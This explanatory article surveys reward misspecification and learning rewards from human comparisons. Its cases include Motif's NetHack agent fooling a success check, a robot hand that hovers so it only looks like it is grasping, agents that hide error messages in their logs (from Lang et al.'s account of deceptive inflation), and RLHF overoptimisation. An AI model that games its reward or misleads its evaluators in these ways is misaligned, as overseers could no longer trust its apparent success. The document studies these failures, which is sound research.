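The study also looked for *overfitting*, here meaning that a reward function works well with the algorithm and settings its designer used to test it, but worse than some alternative with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. They had rejected another of their own functions that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the rejected function kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps during training, and the submitted one for about 1,000.

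The 68% figure has two caveats. Booth and colleagues set the threshold for "clearly better" at 20,000 steps out of a possible million, and they ran the comparison without the algorithm that the participant had chosen. A participant who only wanted a good result with that algorithm may have chosen sensibly.

Their computer experiments are stronger evidence that the effect is real. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in a smaller test with 107 functions participants had written, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. A designer who has tested a reward thoroughly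 with one algorithm may therefore know little about how it will work with another.

The study used only one gridworld and gave participants little time. The true reward was also easy to write, so the study provides no evidence about goals that people can't put into a formula. But it does show that knowledgeable people often replace a correct reward with a faulty one because they want to help the agent learn. Learning the reward from human data is one response to this, but keeping the correct reward would have been simpler here.

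### Self-driving rewards that prefer a crash

Driving is closer to the tasks for which a correct reward is hard to write. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues, so they did not select papers for their failures. They studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the papers' authors.

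They developed eight checks. Four identify definite problems: unsafe shaping, preferences that contradict what people agree on, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that agents have learned to exploit. The other four are warning signs: missing considerations, considerations counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

The check on preferences compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Presumably everybody would prefer the second. But an invented reward function that gives 1 point for each percent of the route and subtracts 40 for a collision scores the crash higher, at 50 − 40 = 10 points against 0 for staying parked. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of those nine also scored the crash higher.

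Raising the invented penalty to 150 points corrects the order, because the crash is now worth −100. But the check on risk asks how reliable a car has to be before the reward favours driving over staying parked. If the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, the two options are equally good when

100p − 100(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.5. The reward would approve of any car that crashed on fewer than half of its trips. To demand at least 999 safe trips for every crash, the penalty would have to be 99,950 points.

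Knox and colleagues compared the nine published reward functions with rough estimates of how often Americans crash. None required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as such a driver has. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply, but excluding it barely changes the result.

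Most of the papers also had problems on the other checks. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with a separate statement of the true reward or a guarantee that shaping was safe.

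These results concern what the reward functions favour, not how the trained cars drove. Designers may also have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because an agent that still drives badly can learn from a heavy penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, but recommend starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Either way, the researchers still have a reward function that matches what they want.

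They found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes like the boat's lagoon. They reason that designers would have noticed such behaviour and changed the reward, since all eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This method probably removes many of the striking failures, but it is less likely to reveal that a reward allows far too many crashes, because an agent may never have been good enough for that flaw to show.

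### Better practice

The simplest remedy that follows from both studies is to use one function to define the task and judge the result, and a separate shaped reward to train the agent. Designers can then freely tune the shaped reward to help the agent learn. This would have helped most of the participants in the gridworld study, and it makes errors like the flipped brick easy to detect, because the shaped reward rises while the bricks remain unstacked.

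But this requires somebody to write the first function. Knox and colleagues tried to do so for parts of the driving task and had trouble even with progress. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route that the car completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the others, although the researchers would much rather use the second. Obeying the law is no easier to express as a reward, because penalties come as fines, lost time and occasionally prison.

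One suggestion is to express every term in the reward function in money. American government agencies already put a value on reducing the risk of death, which the Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Using such a figure would at least base a collision penalty on something other than whatever made training work.

Checking a reward for a complicated environment is also laborious. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of rewards for autonomous driving, found no comprehensive method of validating them apart from these eight checks. It describes working out by hand whether a driving reward encourages bad behaviour in any situation as impractical, and suggests programs that generate dangerous traffic situations as a possible first step towards automatic testing.

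A reward model fitted to people's choices should rank a crash and a parked car correctly, because people comparing the two would. An acceptable crash rate seems much harder to learn this way, because nobody can tell one crash in a thousand trips from one in a million by watching a few clips. Knox and colleagues add that many methods learn only how to weight considerations a designer has already chosen, although neural networks can avoid this limitation. They also see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward fully without already knowing the true one, and suggest applying their checks to learned rewards as well.

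### Language models that write reward code

Another reply is to automate the trial and error. *Eureka*, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, gives the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, and prompts it to write reward functions as programs. The system trains an agent with each program, measures how well the agents do the task, and returns the results to the language model, which writes improved versions. Across 29 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics, its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

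This is strong evidence that people no longer write the best shaping rewards, at least for simulated robots. A program can try far more versions than a person, who may also get attached to a first idea. But the program may overfit, because it selects rewards by how well they work with a particular algorithm. Booth and colleagues raise this concern about automated reward design in general, and suggest that searching for the reward and the other settings together may work better than fixing the reward first.

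But *Eureka* ranks its candidates with a human-written measure of success, such as how fast a robot runs or whether an object has reached its target. If that measure has a loophole, the search will favour rewards that help agents find it.

Something similar happened with Motif, a system by Klissarov and colleagues (2024) that Dharna and colleagues include in their collection. Motif fitted a reward model to a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in NetHack, instead of having the language model write reward code. One task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, which no earlier method had managed, but it did so without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random, and waited until a monster next to it looked like the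 Oracle. The program that checked for success counted this as reaching the real one.

The loophole was in the hand-written check, and earlier agents had never found it. The researchers suspect that the learned reward helped their agent explore better and so reach rarer parts of the game. If they are right, a better reward for learning made a flaw in the measure of success more important. Automated design can write the hints, but somebody still has to provide the measure it uses to select them. Where nobody can write that measure as a program, a person has to look at what the agent does and judge it.

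## A backflip and a robot hand: learning a reward from human comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a system around that kind of human judgement. A person cannot watch everything an agent does, since training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model fitted to their choices scored the rest.

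### From choices to a reward function

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
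3. The system refits the reward model to the comparisons it has collected, and the agent continues training on the new version.

Fitting the model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to each step of the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

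P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the sums are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how likely each is to win.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is

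loss = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)].

Here μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie. The system discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip, as the model predicted, and 1.31 if they chose the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one.

The model adds up the rewards within a clip before comparing the total with the person's choice. This avoids part of the problem that Booth and colleagues found when people judged one moment at a time. But the clips are so short that nobody says directly how rewards should add up over a whole task. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

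They also averaged several reward models and mostly asked people about the clips the models disagreed on, although on some tasks choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and keeps the model from predicting any choice with more than 95% confidence.

The same approach later became a common way to train chat assistants on human approval. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) say in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that the formula and the loss are still the usual choice for learning rewards from comparisons.

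### Robots and Atari games with the reward hidden

The first experiments used tasks that already had a written reward. The agent never saw this reward, but the researchers used it to measure the agent's performance. They also removed indirect clues to it, for instance by blacking out the score in Atari games. Contractors gave most of the feedback, following short instructions. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to choose the higher robot if the distances were similar. These experiments therefore tested whether an agent can learn from comparisons a goal that somebody has already put into words.

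On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the written reward. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with 1,400 comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher written reward, and these agents did slightly better than those trained on the written reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. However, they ran each task only once with human feedback, and on two of the eight a researcher gave the feedback.

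A more recent test with Hopper is less encouraging. Muslimani and colleagues converted human ratings into comparisons, about 5,700 per person, and fitted reward models to them. Agents trained on these models reached a return of about 1,000, compared with about 2,500 for agents trained on the written reward. One possible reason is that the ratings came from an existing dataset, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept asking people about their agent's current behavior.

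Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. Training on the program's comparisons matched or came close to training on the game's score in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came near it in Seaquest and Qbert, but never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a summary for general readers, lists Qbert and Breakout as games in which the method "failed to work at all".

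Human comparisons worked better than the score in Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes anyone, but people tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car. Their comparisons acted as a form of reward shaping, though without the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping.

The feedback was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

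### A backflip learned and a backflip written

The method is most useful for goals that have no reward function yet. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. They also taught an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, which the game's score doesn't reward.

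OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post announcing the work, describes a rival attempt. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, and arrived at

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s).

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the simulated robot, explains the measurements in the formula. Here b is the robot's speed of backward rotation, h is its height and s is its backward speed. The remaining term, p, is the sum, across the three motors, of each motor's force times the speed of its joint, so it is high when the motors are driving the joints hard.

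Suppose the robot turns backwards at 4 radians per second at its standing height of 1.25 metres, and p and s are zero. Its reward at that step is 4 × 1.375 = 5.5. Half a metre higher, the reward would be 6.1. Because the formula multiplies everything by b, a jump without rotation gets no reward.

The formula has no term for landing upright or completing a flip. It also has a flaw that lets a forward roll earn points. When the robot rolls forwards, b is negative, which normally makes the reward negative. But if the joints are moving fast against the push of the motors, p can be negative enough to make the bracket negative too, and the reward becomes positive. The agent evidently didn't settle on forward rolls, since OpenAI reports that the written reward produced a backflip.

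OpenAI called this backflip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. The researchers were judging two videos themselves, and they report no ratings from anyone else. They had also written the formula and given the feedback on the backflip, so their judgement is weak evidence of how other people would have compared the two flips. It is still plausible, because a person comparing clips can favour a graceful flip without being able to define grace, and the formula has no term for grace.

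The contrast supports the claim that people can convey some goals faster by recognising good behaviour than by describing it. It does not show that nobody could write the reward, since two hours' work produced a usable formula for the backflip, although Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how to write one for these new behaviours.

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) got a different result in an independent test, reported in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*. In eight seconds, their agent trained on the written formula did two flips, while the one trained on comparisons did only one. However, they collected 350 comparisons instead of 900, and they were promoting their own method, in which people rate how closely the agent's movements match a video.

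The agent trained with their method also managed two flips, but it scored about 3,400 on the written formula, compared with 19,900 for the agent trained on the formula. Two agents with the same number of flips can therefore differ almost sixfold in score, so the formula is a poor measure of how many flips a robot has done, even though it works as a reward for teaching a backflip. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) nevertheless replaces the human judge with a program that compares clips of Hopper using this formula, which Christiano and colleagues wrote. The learned reward in that experiment can therefore only be as good as the written one.

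Learning from comparisons also leaves some design decisions to the researcher, such as the form of the reward model. People's choices may contain information that a reward model of the wrong form cannot represent. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), researchers used 300 human queries to teach Hopper a double backflip. To reward two rotations in one jump, the reward model must consider what happened earlier in the jump. An agent whose reward model considered only the present moment failed to learn the double flip.

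Language models can now write reward code, so the two hours the researchers spent on their formula are a weaker argument for comparisons. But the code still needs checking. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a language model wrote reward functions for flips from a description of the task. One of them includes a term that rewards how fast Hopper's foot joint turns in either direction, so that term does not distinguish a backflip from a forward flip.

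Muslimani and colleagues compared writing a reward function with learning one more systematically. They asked 11 practitioners to choose eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The practitioners saw examples of an expert's preferences and could check whether their weights agreed with those preferences. Those who also received a score for overall agreement adjusted their weights 44 times on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The others made 50 adjustments, and their agents landed in 20% of attempts. When the weights were instead fitted to 148 of the expert's comparisons, agents landed in 50% of attempts with the usual loss function and 70% with a new one the researchers designed. Agents trained on the task's standard written reward landed in 100% of attempts.

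The groups were small and the results varied a lot, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the ordering makes sense. Learning a reward can save effort and do about as well as a practitioner tuning one by hand, though a good written reward, where one exists, may still be much better.

### A hand between the camera and the object

OpenAI's post also describes a failure. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on a screen. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

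The evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint, as Dharna and colleagues point out. In a flat picture, a hand hovering between the camera and the ball covers part of the ball, just as a grasping hand does. Hovering won approval and is easier than grasping, so trial and error was likely to find it first. The agent didn't need any notion of an evaluator for this to happen, though retellings often say it tricked its evaluators.

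This is *evaluator error*, a mistake in the human judgements used to fit the reward model. Suppose people compare three clips: a hand gripping the ball, a hand hovering in front of it and a hand far away. They prefer each of the first two to the distant hand 90% of the time, and choose between those two at random. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly if the grip and the hovering hand both have a total reward 2.2 higher than the distant hand, because a difference of 2.2 predicts a 90% preference.

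The reward model fits the data correctly. A larger network, or one given the exact positions of the hand and the ball, would learn the same rewards because people's choices don't favour the grip. Asking a thousand more people would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise.

The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time doesn't help either, because it is meant for slips such as pressing the wrong key. If people could tell gripping from hovering but sometimes pressed the wrong key, they would still choose the grip in most comparisons, and it would receive the higher reward. Here people made the same mistake every time they saw the same picture, so the mistakes did not average out.

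More feedback during training would not have corrected the robot hand either. DeepMind presents a person's ability to notice and correct undesired behaviour as an important safety feature. This works for faults the person can see, such as the endless rallies of a Pong agent whose feedback had stopped early. But people who think a hovering hand is grasping will keep approving of it. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly list inaccurate human feedback separately from poor generalisation, in which the reward model misjudges behaviour unlike anything in its training data.

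### What people see and what they infer

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a person sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest and chooses the behaviour that seems better on average. If what happened fully determines what the person sees, the standard method learns how good the behaviour looks to them rather than how good it is, even with unlimited comparisons.

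For the robot hand, suppose that a real grasp is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0. Someone who sees the hand covering the ball thinks that there is an 80% chance of a real grasp. The apparent value is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

for both behaviours, because they produce the same picture. The person overrates hovering by 0.8 and underrates grasping by 0.2.

Lang and colleagues also prove that this can cause two kinds of fault. Suppose one policy looks best, but a different policy that looks worse is truly best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best must then lead people to overestimate it more (*deceptive inflation*), give up some true reward to stop people from underestimating it (*overjustification*), or both.

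Their examples involve an agent that installs software while a person reads a log of its work. The agent can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the person may assume that the agent never tried to install it, which seems better than a failed attempt. Training then favours hiding the errors. In another example, the log also omits successful installations. If the person suspects that the agent skipped the step, training can favour long, detailed logs that the person would rather not read.

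A learning method could in principle correct for what people cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases, and it led to the best policy in three of them. But the method needed an exact model of what the person would believe after each observation, which is hard to get for real people. Even with such a model, the person's choices may not contain enough information to identify the right reward.

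Comparisons can also leave out important considerations. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large motor forces. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties before their experiments because people cannot see forces in a video. This was reasonable for testing the method, but a real robot that has to save energy or protect its motors would need that part of its reward from another source.

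### White lines and extra cameras

OpenAI's researchers dealt with the hovering hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth. They wrote that this addressed the problem, but their post gives no figures.

The repair is much like adding a condition to a written reward, as in the Lego block example. In both cases, somebody first has to notice the bad behaviour. With the hand, somebody had to realise that it wasn't grasping anything, even though the people giving feedback thought it was.

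But the white lines probably fix more failures than one extra condition in a written reward would. A rule against hovering directly in front of the object might still allow the hand to hover slightly to one side. A person who can judge depth will recognise both as failures without anyone having to list them. The drawback is that a depth cue improves only future comparisons, whereas a new condition takes effect immediately. The earlier comparisons are still wrong, so the researchers have to discard them or collect enough new ones to outweigh them.

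A written reward might have avoided this fault. In a simulation, a program can check whether the fingers touch the object and whether the object rises with them, regardless of the camera's position. Such a reward could have had its own loopholes, as the one in the Lego experiment did. But if a program can measure an important part of the task, replacing that measurement with a person's impression of a video can make the reward worse.

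Better views also help only if people know what to look for. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats carelessness and missing information as problems that better practice can reduce, but considers tasks that are too difficult for people to judge a more fundamental limitation. It cites a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

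Robotics researchers now often use AI models as judges, and these models can have the same trouble with viewpoints. In *RMTL* (2026), a model that processes both images and text scores a robot arm from six cameras, partly because the gripper may hide the object from one of them. The reward is the average of the six scores. If hovering looks like a grasp from only one camera, it still earns extra reward, but only about a sixth of what it would earn if that camera were the only one.

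People who realise that a view is inadequate can at least answer "can't tell", which keeps the comparison out of the data. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 automated judges recognise this situation, using a collection of 1,117 videos of real robots. None of the judges signalled that they lacked the view needed to decide whether the robot had succeeded.

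## Atari games and text summaries: agents that exploited a learned reward

A learned reward can also fail when the feedback contains no human error. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used a program that read the game score to make the comparisons, and they collected all of them at the start of training. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, training this way sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but did not win any. They kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

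This probably happened because an untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips contained many lost points and few won ones. A reward model fitted to those clips can learn that missing is bad without learning much about winning, and an agent that never misses then has little more reward to gain. The reward model received no later comparisons that could correct this.

### New agents on frozen reward models

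*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examined this kind of failure in nine games. The agents first learned to imitate an expert player. They then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward, while the reward model received up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest at a gradually falling rate. In most runs, a program with access to the score again judged the comparisons. The method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outplayed humans in two, Pong and Enduro.

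The researchers then took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although having a fully trained reward model from the first step could have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed.

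One reason is that comparisons leave out a lot of information. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and the reward model learns very little from those pairs. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another, so a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in the same way as to one worth 100.

The learned rewards were also imprecise about timing. They generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues think that agents exploited this imprecision. For example, a reward model might give credit for walking up to a key instead of for picking it up. The total would be right for an agent that then takes the key, but another agent could step back and forth in front of it and collect the credit each time. This learned reward would have the same flaw as the hand-written one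 that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles.

### How far fresh feedback helps

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. They conclude that keeping a person in the training loop effectively prevents it in Atari games. If the reward model and the agent train together, an exploit that becomes common in the agent's play also appears in the clips the annotator reviews. The annotator marks it down, and the next version of the reward model gives it less reward.

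The frozen runs are good evidence for this, but mainly for annotators who recognise an exploit when they see one, as a program that reads the score always does. When human contractors gave the feedback instead, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes in 5 to 10% of the answers explain part of the difference in Montezuma's Revenge. But the contractors also tried to encourage behaviour they thought would help. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. More feedback of the same kind would probably not have corrected this.

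Even with feedback from a program, agents never learned to surface in the submarine game Seaquest. The researchers had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, and agents gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than they lost to the penalty. The program based its feedback on this written reward, so the learned reward had the same flaw. With feedback throughout training, agents scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for agents trained directly on the score. That comparison is not quite fair, because the second group received the score at every step, while the first got feedback on less than 1% of its experience.

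Agents that trained alongside their reward models still sometimes got worse for a while as their predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. The contractors labelled new clips only about every six hours, and an agent took about 1.2 million steps between batches. A temporary decline is harmless in a game, but a robot, or a program with access to people's accounts, could do a lot of damage before the next labels arrived. The clips are also a small random sample, so they might not include an exploit that is rare but serious.

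### Summaries that got worse with more training

Researchers at OpenAI found the same problem in language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The basic method was the same as for the backflip, except that people compared pairs of summaries of the same post instead of video clips. The dataset eventually contained almost 65,000 comparisons.

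The method worked well at first. People preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model with about ten times as many parameters that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

The researchers tested how far they could push this by training a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model. Each policy had a different penalty for departing from the model it started from, and those with weaker penalties optimised harder. People then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the ratings, but with more optimisation they fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with summaries people liked less.

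One of the worst summaries is of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continues with three question marks in a row, more misspellings, swearing and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a dishonest roommate use much of the same wording. All three still convey roughly what the posts are about, but probably few people would choose them. The comparisons presumably contained very little text like this, so the reward model had no good evidence of how people would judge it.

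A reward model can fail like this even when it is accurate on ordinary text. The larger of the final reward models agreed with the people comparing summaries about as often as those people agreed with each other. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When somebody had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time, while the reward model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time. A bias of this size has little effect on average accuracy, but an optimiser can keep exploiting it.

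The study also compared the learned reward with a written one, ROUGE, a standard automatic measure for summaries. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and picked the one with the highest ROUGE score, then did the same with three of their reward models. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a substantially lower level. The comparison is fair because the task and the method of optimisation were the same. The learned reward was considerably better and could be optimised further before quality fell, but quality still fell eventually.

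The pattern is apparently common. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, describes runs that look healthy because the training reward keeps rising, even though performance on other tests peaks and then declines.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human ratings would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score counted as the true reward. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Finally, they optimised language models against these smaller proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

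They optimised in two ways. One was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-n, changes the language model itself.

Both needed a measure of how far the optimised policy had moved from the one it started as. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the new policy gives. Suppose that a model at first answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and after training says "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is then

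0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37,

using natural logarithms. It is zero if the two policies are the same. Since the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues use its square root, d, which is about 0.61 here. For best-of-n there is a formula: the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9, so d is about 2.4.

The gain in gold reward over the starting policy, R, followed a simple curve for each method:

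best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the true reward improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1:

| Distance d | Initial trend, αd | Loss, βd² | True gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
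| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/2β = 5. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that point the optimised policy is worse than the original. These coefficients are only for illustration. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each question, so the peak could be observed in practice only if β were larger relative to α.

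With reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5, with a gain of 1.8, and the gain falls to zero at about 12.2. The decline is gentler than with best-of-n, since the gain disappears at 2.7 times the peak distance instead of exactly twice.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be quite right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

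Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward began to fall later. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

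This last result complicates the claim that stronger optimisers find more flaws. More optimisation exposed more flaws here, but a larger model did not expose them sooner. However, the researchers compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can, and models have become far more capable since 2022.

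### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, with the true reward and the noise both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the true reward, and the other point is noise. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore keeps raising the true reward, though only half as fast as the proxy.

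The true reward falls only if the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, the reward model learns that length is good. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

Overoptimization also occurs in newer methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also describes these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

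The gold model also leaves out the errors of human judges. Its choices define the true reward, so they can't be wrong in the way that people's judgments of the hovering robot hand were, an example Gao and colleagues mention. The proxies may also resemble the gold model more than they resemble people, since all are language models of the same family. The curves therefore show what happens when the judge is perfect and only the fitted model has errors. With human judges, the true reward could start to fall earlier.

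### More labels and fresh labels

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much the obvious remedy, more data, helps. They had a gold model with 70 billion parameters compare between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, then fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to its choices. The highest true reward that each proxy could reach before overoptimisation set in grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

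This growth is very slow. If the curve continued to hold, another improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion. The exact formula is less certain than the slowness, because a curve based on log M fitted some of the data almost equally well. Even when the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the answers, the growth followed much the same pattern.

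A mathematical model in the same paper helps to explain this. It treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the best that any policy can do is to pick the best answer it has data on, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as their number grows. If a fraction p of these answers suits a given question, and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, the gain is at most

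σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is about 3.9, however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to about 4.5. The model makes the severe assumption that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair. Real reward models generalise beyond the pairs they are trained on, but their results followed a similar curve.

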